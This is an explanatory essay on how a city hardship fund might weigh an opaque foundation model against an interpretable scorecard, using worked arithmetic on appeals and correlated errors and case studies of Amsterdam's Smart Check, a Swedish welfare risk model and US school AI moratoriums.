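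A model can make accurate predictions about past records and still be dangerous to use, as a project on pneumonia showed. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in a 2015 paper. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model's prediction to decide who needed care, patients could have died. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned this pattern and perhaps others like it, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

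Doctors in Sweden's MASAI trial benefited from opaque AI without needing to understand how it worked. More than 100,000 women had breast screening, either with AI support or with the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

A trial like this gives the kind of assurance that London asks of his opponents, and we should require it of opaque models too. Hatherley and his co-authors show that a less accurate system could help patients more, but they don't show how often it would. The hardship fund can find this out more easily than a hospital can, because it can count the people who received a grant.

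### Mistakes that survive an appeal

Let E be the number of people a system wrongly refuses in a year, and let c be the share of those refusals that the city corrects on appeal. The number of wrong refusals that remain is

E(1 − c)

Here is how that might look at the fund, with invented figures:

| | Scorecard | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, E | 900 | 700 |
| Share corrected on appeal, c | 50% | 20% |
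| Corrected | 450 | 140 |
| Remaining | 450 | 560 |

The model makes 200 fewer mistakes but leaves 110 more people without money they were entitled to. The city corrects fewer of the model's mistakes because applicants can't tell what to dispute without the true reason for a decision.

If the model makes 700 wrong refusals (E = 700), it does better than the scorecard only if the city corrects more than about 36% of them (1 − 450/700). If the correction rate stayed at 20%, the model would have to make no more than 562 wrong refusals. A vendor who promises to cut errors by 22%, from 900 to 700, would then need to cut them by about 38%.

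The city might well raise the model's correction rate above 36%. A caseworker who phones every refused applicant and asks for proof of her last day at work can discover a wrong date without knowing why the model refused her. But the calls would also help people refused by the scorecard. If they raised the scorecard's correction rate to 70%, only 270 of its wrong refusals would remain, and the city would have to correct more than 61% of the model's wrong refusals to leave fewer. The city should test both systems with the same appeals service and check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed, since otherwise it can't know E or c.

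Appeals also take time, which the formula leaves out. With the scorecard, 450 people get their grant late, compared with 140 with the model. Suppose a late grant does a fraction d of the harm of no grant at all. The total harm is then 450 + 450d for the scorecard and 560 + 140d for the model, and the two are equal when d is about 0.35. If waiting six weeks for heating money is more than about a third as bad as never receiving it, the model does less total harm. The city can't find d by testing, because it depends on how the city values the two harms.

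The city should count wrong grants separately. People rarely appeal against money they weren't supposed to get, so appeals will correct almost none of these mistakes and will leave any advantage the model has in avoiding them almost unchanged.

### When everyone uses the same model

So far the city has been the only buyer, but several organisations may buy the same model, and then their mistakes will tend to fall on the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, presents a mathematical model of a version of this problem. Employers hire one after another from the same group of candidates, and each can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that even when the algorithm is more accurate than any of the evaluators and is the better choice for each employer, the employers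 can end up with worse staff overall than if they had all used their own evaluators.

In an invented example of how this can happen, two employers each want to hire one of three applicants, two of whom are good and one weak. The employers choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

| | Separate interviewers | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the weak candidate first | 20% | 10% |
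| Ranks the weak candidate second | 40% | 45% |
| Ranks the weak candidate last | 40% | 45% |
| One of the employers hires the weak candidate | 52% | 55% |

The algorithm is better at spotting the weak candidate. But if both employers use it, whoever chooses second takes the next name on the same list. One of them therefore hires the weak candidate whenever the algorithm doesn't rank that person last, which is 55% of the time.

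With separate interviewers, the first employer hires the weak candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second employer's interviewer assesses the two remaining candidates afresh and prefers the weak one 40% of the time. That adds 32 percentage points, so one of the two employers hires the weak candidate 52% of the time.

While both employers use the algorithm, neither has a reason to go back to its own interviewer, because switching back alone would raise its chance of hiring the weak candidate from 27.5% to 28%. A good enough algorithm would still be worth sharing. In this example, it would only have to rank the weak candidate last more than 48% of the time.

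People refused by the hardship fund may turn to a local charity. Suppose all 10,000 applicants approach both, and both use the same criteria. If caseworkers at each wrongly refuse 9% of applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly refuse only about 81 of the same people. If both organisations instead use a model that wrongly refuses 7%, and it makes the same mistakes at each, that number rises to 700. Real figures would probably fall in between, because the same wrong date on a form can mislead separate caseworkers, and two organisations can give one model different instructions.

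Buying from another developer may not help the charity much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that guessed independently among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even from different developers.

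Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from late 2026. In families of questions where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same question about the position of objects, though they rarely failed its three close variants. This is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions that models were known to get wrong.

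Before it buys a system, the city should therefore ask which systems are used by the charities its refused applicants turn to. It can also run a charity's model on the city's test files and count how many people both models wrongly refuse. If neither model can handle our applicant's payslip, a second application won't help her unless a person reads it.

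## Choosing between performance and other values

Suppose the city finds in its tests that the foundation model leaves fewer people wrongly refused than the scorecard does, even after appeals. The city may still decide against the model, because accuracy isn't all it wants from a hardship fund. Some applicants would lose money because of that decision, so the city has to be able to tell them what it protected instead and why that justified their loss.

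### What the city might want besides accuracy

| Value | What it protects | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The ability of staff, auditors and applicants to check how the system reached a result | Nobody can say why the city refused a particular person |
| Human connection | Applicants' interest in having someone listen and answer | A refused applicant can't reach a person |
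| Contestability | An applicant's chance of getting a wrong decision overturned | The panel looks at the same incomplete file and repeats the mistake |
| Fairness | Groups of applicants, from suffering more than their share of the mistakes | Wrong refusals are much more common in one group |
| Privacy | Applicants' control over who learns about their lives | Bank statements go to companies the applicant has never heard of |
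| Independence from a supplier | The city's freedom to question, change or leave the system | The city couldn't run the fund for a month without the supplier |

The scorecard tends to be better for privacy because it needs only five facts about our applicant. The foundation model uses her bank statements, which may show where she shops, who lends her money and which clinic she attends. The city can also easily lose its independence without noticing. If it lets its caseworkers go and the supplier doubles its price two years later, nobody will be left who knows how to run the fund without the model.

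Some of these values matter mainly because they serve other values. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, examine why a medical-imaging researcher might use a foundation model or train a smaller one from scratch. Explainability is a reason to train one's own, but they think that people outside research mostly want it for the sake of trust, regulation or fairness. Fairness could favour either choice. A model trained on very large and varied data might treat groups more evenly, but in their experience most foundation models in the field each come from a single centre and dataset. Independence could also favour either choice, because a free foundation model can help researchers in poorer countries do work they couldn't otherwise afford, but can also leave them dependent on the richer country that hosts it.

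Baxter and Germani reached this list by reasoning, without surveying anyone, so it can't show how common each motive is. Their method is still useful to the city. If the council wants interpretability only so that applicants can contest refusals, a caseworker who decides every disputed case afresh may serve that purpose just as well. In that case, the council may also count the same benefit twice if it scores interpretability and the ability to contest refusals separately when it compares systems.

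### What researchers count as success

A supplier will probably emphasise accuracy first, and most of the research behind its product has the same emphasis. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main non-technical parts of each paper sentence by sentence, noted every quality presented as desirable, and identified 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise to new data or tasks in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15% explained how the work would meet a need in society, and just two papers mentioned any potential harm.

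This doesn't show what hospitals, banks or cities value. Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers, whose authors wrote for expert reviewers and had little space. Someone who publishes a faster training method without mentioning justice may still care a great deal about justice. The newest papers in the sample are also from 2019, before the term "foundation model" existed.

But organisations do inherit the researchers' measurements, which consistently averaged performance over individual predictions and gave each the same weight. At the hardship fund, that would make refusing a woman whose heating is off as bad as giving a grant to someone who narrowly fails to qualify. A city that thinks the first mistake is worse has to give it more weight in its own tests. It will probably also have to collect its own figures on explanations and contact, because the supplier is unlikely to have any.

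### Who may turn down a better system

Bommasani and colleagues based the right to prefer another system on respect for persons. The principle comes from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979 to protect people who take part in medical and behavioural research. According to the report (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*), respecting people's autonomy means giving weight to their considered opinions and choices. It is disrespectful to override those choices, or to withhold information that people need to make them, without a compelling reason.

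This is a good reason for the city to tell applicants about the model and let them choose a caseworker instead, but a weaker reason to reject the model altogether. A patient who declines a treatment decides for herself, but a city that rejects the model decides for 10,000 applicants, some of whom would have gladly accepted it. Respect for persons requires the city to find out what applicants want rather than guess.

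The sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) studied people who resist medical and genetic technology. In *Informed Refusal*, she argues that discussions of informed consent usually link giving people information with getting their permission. An institution that took informed refusal as seriously as consent would expect some people to say no and prepare for it.

One of her cases shows what happens when it doesn't. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a project that used DNA and chemical tests of hair and nails to check whether asylum seekers, mainly from East Africa, came from the country they named. Geneticists said the tests couldn't establish nationality. Giving samples was officially voluntary, but the official handling the case could treat refusal as a sign that the person was lying. Asylum seekers risked deportation if they objected, so scientists and refugee advocates had to object for them.

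The hardship fund could make a milder version of the same mistake. It might add a box to its form that says "I would like a caseworker to decide", but applicants don't have a real choice if the caseworker takes six weeks longer than the model, or if staff assume that anyone who ticks the box has something to hide.

Benjamin also describes a case about group consent. Researchers who published the genomes of several people from southern Africa in 2010 had each participant's consent, but leaders of the San people complained that nobody had approached their councils. At a workshop three years later, council members asked a different group of researchers about training for their community and a share of any benefits. Applicants to a hardship fund don't have a council, but a city could consult a claimants' union or an advice centre, which can study a contract in a way no single applicant can.

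Benjamin also describes a grandmother in the United States, whom she calls Sethe Hart, caring for a 15-year-old with sickle cell disease. Hart turned down every medical study the clinic offered, and she planned daily walks for the girl instead of the inhaler that a specialist had recommended. Benjamin presents this as a considered judgement by someone who had watched other children in such studies become run-down. But Hart was deciding for somebody else, and if the inhaler would have helped, her refusal harmed the girl. A city that turns down a better model is also deciding for other people, who may be harmed by its refusal. Benjamin warns against treating resistance as good in itself.

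The Belmont Report also supports this objection, because respect for persons is only one of its three principles. Beneficence requires people to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms, and the report counts it as an injustice to deny someone, without good reason, a benefit she is entitled to. If the scorecard leaves 100 more people without their grants each year, those people go without them so that everybody else can have clear letters, and they don't know that they are among the 100.

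Citing autonomy doesn't remove that loss. The city can reduce it by spending the money it saves on a better appeals process or on help with the form. If a large gap remains, the case for declining the model becomes weak, at least for the parts of the work that the model clearly does better. It would help the councillors to imagine explaining their vote to the 100 people in person.

People also argue that declining a technology is pointless because somebody else will use it anyway. This argument is weak in the case of the hardship fund, since no one else can decide its applications. It is stronger for a bank, whose competitors may adopt the model and take its customers. But if the bank declines the model, people whom its competitors wrongly refuse have somewhere else to apply.

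### What people say they prefer

People say they want to understand AI systems, but they mostly choose accuracy if they can't have both. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK. In the first, 170 people rated how important an explanation was for 20 uses of AI, even if the AI was accurate. They rated explanations most important for uses such as parole reviews and least important for uses such as organising photographs. Later studies found that explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high and when resources, such as vaccines, were scarce; both conditions apply to hardship grants.

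The researchers then gave people a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people moved the slider towards accuracy, and they moved it slightly further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, these increases were tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity.

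The slider pushes people towards accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone can explain it. No city would face that choice. Nussberger and colleagues also point out that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more important. So the result shows that most people won't give up accuracy entirely, but not whether they would accept 91% instead of 93% accuracy in return for a reason they could check.

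Two UK citizens' juries of 18 members each spent five days comparing three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in the other settings they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations could help people improve their prospects and help staff find bias. Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country, but their reasoning applies well to the hardship fund. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while our applicant could find her payslip if she knew the true reason for the decision.

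More recent research suggests that the city should be careful about whose opinion it asks. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and the UK about AI that would decide welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. In a representative American sample, people would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections to get a decision a week sooner. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), people who claimed welfare benefits answered 5.9 points lower on average than people who didn't. In a British study about Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit there, the gap was 5.7 points.

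Some participants had to guess how the other group would answer. In the British study, claimants guessed the views of non-claimants almost exactly. Non-claimants thought claimants were 4.2 points keener on AI than they were, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed another benefit in the past, didn't noticeably improve the guesses. Hearing that a claimant could challenge a rejection didn't change anyone's preferences.

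The differences are small, and the study compared speed with accuracy rather than interpretability with accuracy. But most councillors and voters have never applied to a hardship fund. If the city follows a poll of all its residents, it will mostly be acting on the preferences of people the decision doesn't affect.

### Weighted scores and minimum requirements

Once the city knows what it values, it needs some way to compare the systems. The most common method is to score each system on every value, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

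| | Scorecard | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70 | 85 |
| Explanation | 95 | 30 |
| Contact with a person | 80 | 40 |

Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to accuracy, and let the other two values split the rest equally. The average of the scorecard's other two scores is 87.5, and the average of the model's is 35. The totals are

Scorecard: 70w + 87.5(1 − w)

Foundation model: 85w + 35(1 − w)

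The model is ahead of the scorecard by 15 points on accuracy and behind by an average of 52.5 on the other two values. If w is the weight on accuracy, the model has the higher overall score only when 15w is greater than 52.5(1 − w), which requires w to be more than about 78%. If all three values count equally, the scorecard is ahead by 82 to 52.

The result depends on how the city turns its measurements into scores, so anyone who wants a different result can get one without changing the facts. In the earlier example, the scorecard wrongly refused 900 of 10,000 applicants and the model 700, so the city could give them 91 and 93 points for accuracy. Many guides to such methods recommend instead stretching the scale so that the worse system gets 0 and the better one gets 100.

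| How the city scores the systems | Weight that accuracy needs for the model to win |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is the share of applicants not wrongly refused (91 and 93) | 96% |
| Accuracy scores as in the first table (70 and 85) | 78% |
| Every value stretched from 0 to 100 | 50% |
| Only accuracy stretched from 0 to 100 | 34% |

An official who likes the model can also add criteria. Suppose all criteria have equal weight, and the city adds speed (40 for the scorecard, 95 for the model) and running costs (50 and 90). The model now wins 68 to 67. An opponent could then split "explanation" into "interpretability" and "contestability", which would put the scorecard ahead again.

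Another drawback of adding up scores is that a high score on one value can make up for a very low score on another. If the law requires the city to explain each refusal, an extra 15 points for accuracy doesn't excuse a failure to explain. The alternative is to set minimum requirements, reject any system that fails one, and choose the best performer among those that pass. If the minimum is 60 for explanation and 60 for contact, the city would reject the model, however accurate it is.

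People can manipulate minimum requirements too. If the city requires at least 75 for accuracy, the scorecard fails as well. That may be useful, because the city then has to look for a system better than either. A system in which the model reads the documents and the scorecard adds up the points might score 80, 85 and 80, and meet every minimum.

The more serious problem is that a minimum requirement hides the harm it can do. A system that scores 59 points for explanation fails even if it would prevent 500 wrong refusals. So the city should work out how many people each requirement would harm. It could ask whether it would still insist on true reasons for every refusal if 20 more people a year went without money they were entitled to, and then try 100 and 500. At some number most councillors will change their minds. Bommasani and colleagues left that number open, and no formula can supply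 it, so the council could decide it by vote.

Minimum requirements make sense for whatever the city owes each applicant, such as a lawful explanation, a fresh decision by a person and protection from discrimination. A more accurate result for somebody else doesn't compensate an applicant who goes without these. Weighted scores are good enough for convenience and cost, where a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.

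Neither the supplier nor the staff who ran the tests should set the requirements and weights, since both may have grown attached to one answer. Elected councillors should make the final decision because voters can remove them. But they should first ask former applicants, including people the fund refused, to propose the minimum requirements, since other people seem to misjudge what claimants want. Everybody should settle the numbers before seeing any system's scores. Afterwards the city should publish the range of weights over which its preferred system still wins. If that system loses when accuracy's weight drops from 50% to 48%, the scores aren't enough to justify choosing it.

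### More than a yes or a no

The city doesn't have to take or leave the whole system.

| Option | At the hardship fund | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the model | It recommends a grant or a refusal on every file | The gain is large, survives appeals, and leaves mistakes that people can spot |
| Confine it to a limited role | It reads documents or approves clear cases, but never refuses anyone | Most of the gain comes from one part of the work |
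| Use an interpretable model | A program fills in and adds up the scorecard | The facts fit into a table |
| Keep people | Caseworkers decide, with the scorecard as a guide | Cases need judgement, or contact is part of the service |
| Decline | The city buys nothing and tackles the problem differently | The task itself is doubtful, or better information would help more |

Confining the model to approvals is often the best compromise. Few people demand reasons for an approval, so an opaque model does less damage when it approves applications than when it refuses them. If the model could approve 5,000 of the 10,000 files by itself, the same caseworkers would have twice as long for each remaining file. The city would still have to check who ends up waiting for a caseworker. If the model is bad at reading payslips from small employers, people who work for them will get their money later than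 other applicants, even though the model never refuses anybody.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose an interpretable model and prepared it with unusual care, but still had to abandon it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, drawing on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

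When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the file to investigators, who can demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a system that would eventually replace the caseworker who picks the files. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

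Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model that performed nearly as well as the best opaque one in the heart-attack study. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, including her assets, her earlier benefits and how many addresses she had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, the model's output was only advisory. One employee would check whether a flagged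 file really needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. In March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate to score everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

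In May 2022 the city tested the model for bias, having defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The model failed badly. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. So leaving nationality and gender out of the data hadn't prevented bias. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

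The developers tried to repair the model by changing the weight of past cases in training. Among applicants whose applications had contained serious errors, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. The model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

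Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, objected that equal totals could hide unequal treatment within groups. An invented example shows how. Suppose there are 100 honest applicants in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags this many of them:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10 | 20 | 30 of 200 |
| Not Dutch | 20 | 10 | 30 of 200 |
| Total | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 60 of 400 |

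The model passes separate tests by nationality and by gender, but it wrongly flags women without Dutch nationality twice as often as Dutch women. The city could also test the four combinations of nationality and gender, but each added characteristic makes the groups smaller and the results less certain.

In the pilot with real applicants, which ran from April to July 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications while a person reviewed the same files. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the files that deserved attention. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

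Some of these differences may have been due to chance, given the size of the pilot. The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but he accepted that the city couldn't be certain it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Interpretability helped in some ways. The city could show outsiders exactly which facts the model used, and the journalists could invent an applicant and watch her score change. But reading the model didn't reveal whom it would treat unfairly. The city learned that by counting wrongful flags, and it could have run the same count on an opaque model. Interpretability also didn't win over the Participation Council, whose members objected to scoring welfare applicants at all.

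Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said this was "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because the city held the model to a standard it didn't apply to its caseworkers. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times. Stopping the pilot was still right, though it left the original problem unsolved. The model was biased and no more accurate than caseworkers, so the city got nothing in return for its cost.

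The public register is also out of date. It lists Smart Check as no longer in use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

### A secret model in Sweden

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, shows what can happen without Amsterdam's precautions. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency introduced a machine-learning system in 2013 that gave people risk scores, and a high score automatically started an investigation. The agency used it to check parents who claimed benefits for days they stayed home with a sick child.

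In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the system wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees disproportionately often. It was also bad at finding men and rich people who had cheated. The agency said the system was lawful and that it couldn't reveal the details because they might help cheats avoid detection. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency stopped using the system during the inspection, and the authority closed the case that November without ruling on whether the system was legal.

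Amsterdam measured the bias in its own system and stopped after a pilot of a few months. The Swedish system had been running for more than a decade before journalists exposed the problem, which the agency's secrecy had made harder to find.

The agency gave different reasons for stopping. It said it wanted to assess whether the system complied with the EU's new AI law. It also said it had no plans to bring the system back, because it now receives absence data from employers. If an employer reports that a parent was at work on the day she claimed to be caring for a sick child, the agency doesn't need to predict anything from her income or education. Similarly, if employers or the tax office could confirm the last day at work of our applicant to the hardship fund, neither system would need to infer which date was right.

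### School districts that changed their minds

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted their students' use of generative AI, which produces text and images. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that New York City planned a one-year pause for all students up to eighth grade, about 600,000 children. High-school students may use AI in limited ways, for example to learn about AI itself or prepare for a career. The rules make exceptions for children with disabilities and children learning English. Teachers may not use AI for grading.

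Los Angeles went further and restricted generative AI for every student. Sunil (2026), in *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*, reports that the restriction covers the 2026–27 school year because the district needs to develop new guidelines. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that the district uses software to block AI tools on its laptops and tablets, and that the announcement surprised both parents and the school board.

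The districts made these decisions about a technology in general, before they had worked out detailed rules, whereas Amsterdam and Sweden gave up particular systems after seeing how they behaved. Waiting can be reasonable when nobody knows the effects on young children and a year's delay does little harm. It would be harder to justify for a hardship fund if tests had already shown that a model would get money to more of the right people. New York's version is closer to what a city should do, because it distinguishes between ages and purposes and protects the children who would lose most from a complete ban.

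The argument that people will use a technology anyway is also stronger for schools, because the software in Los Angeles can't control a student's own phone. But a district that can't keep AI out of homework can still refuse to make it part of its teaching.

Both districts had restricted AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it in January 2023, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched Ed, its own AI platform for students, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). A district can reasonably change its policy when the evidence changes, but if it doesn't say in advance what evidence would change its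 mind, it will find it hard to show that it isn't just following the public mood.

### When to reverse the choice

The hardship fund can avoid this by writing down, before it starts, which results would make it stop. If it adopts the model in any form, it should reconsider when it sees one of these signs:

- Results with real applicants are worse than in the tests. Smart Check lost its whole advantage over caseworkers within a few months. The city could decide beforehand to stop if a quarterly sample shows that more people stay wrongly refused than under the scorecard.
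- One group suffers many more of the wrong refusals. The city should include groups it didn't consider at first, as Amsterdam should have done with parents.
- Refused applicants stop winning appeals, although samples show that the model makes as many mistakes as before. This suggests that people can no longer tell what to dispute.
- Caseworkers almost never disagree with the model, even on test files where the city knows that the model is wrong.
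- The supplier changes the model and won't let the city test the new version, or won't supply the records that the contract promises.

A decision to decline also needs to be reviewed. The scorecard may be making more mistakes than anyone realised, or a neighbouring city may publish good results with a model that leaves refusals to people. Models also improve so quickly that a comparison from last year may be useless. The council should therefore set an end date for its decision, perhaps a year ahead, and repeat the test on fresh files before renewing it.

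The city can reverse its decision only if it still has another system to go back to. Amsterdam could stop its project midway because people had reviewed every file alongside the model. The hardship fund could keep the old method in use permanently by sending a random 5% of applications, or 500 a year, to caseworkers who use the scorecard and never see the model's recommendation. This would keep their skills up and let the city compare the two systems continuously. If the supplier raised its price or the model failed, the city wouldn't have to recruit and train a whole team while 10,000 people waited for heating money.
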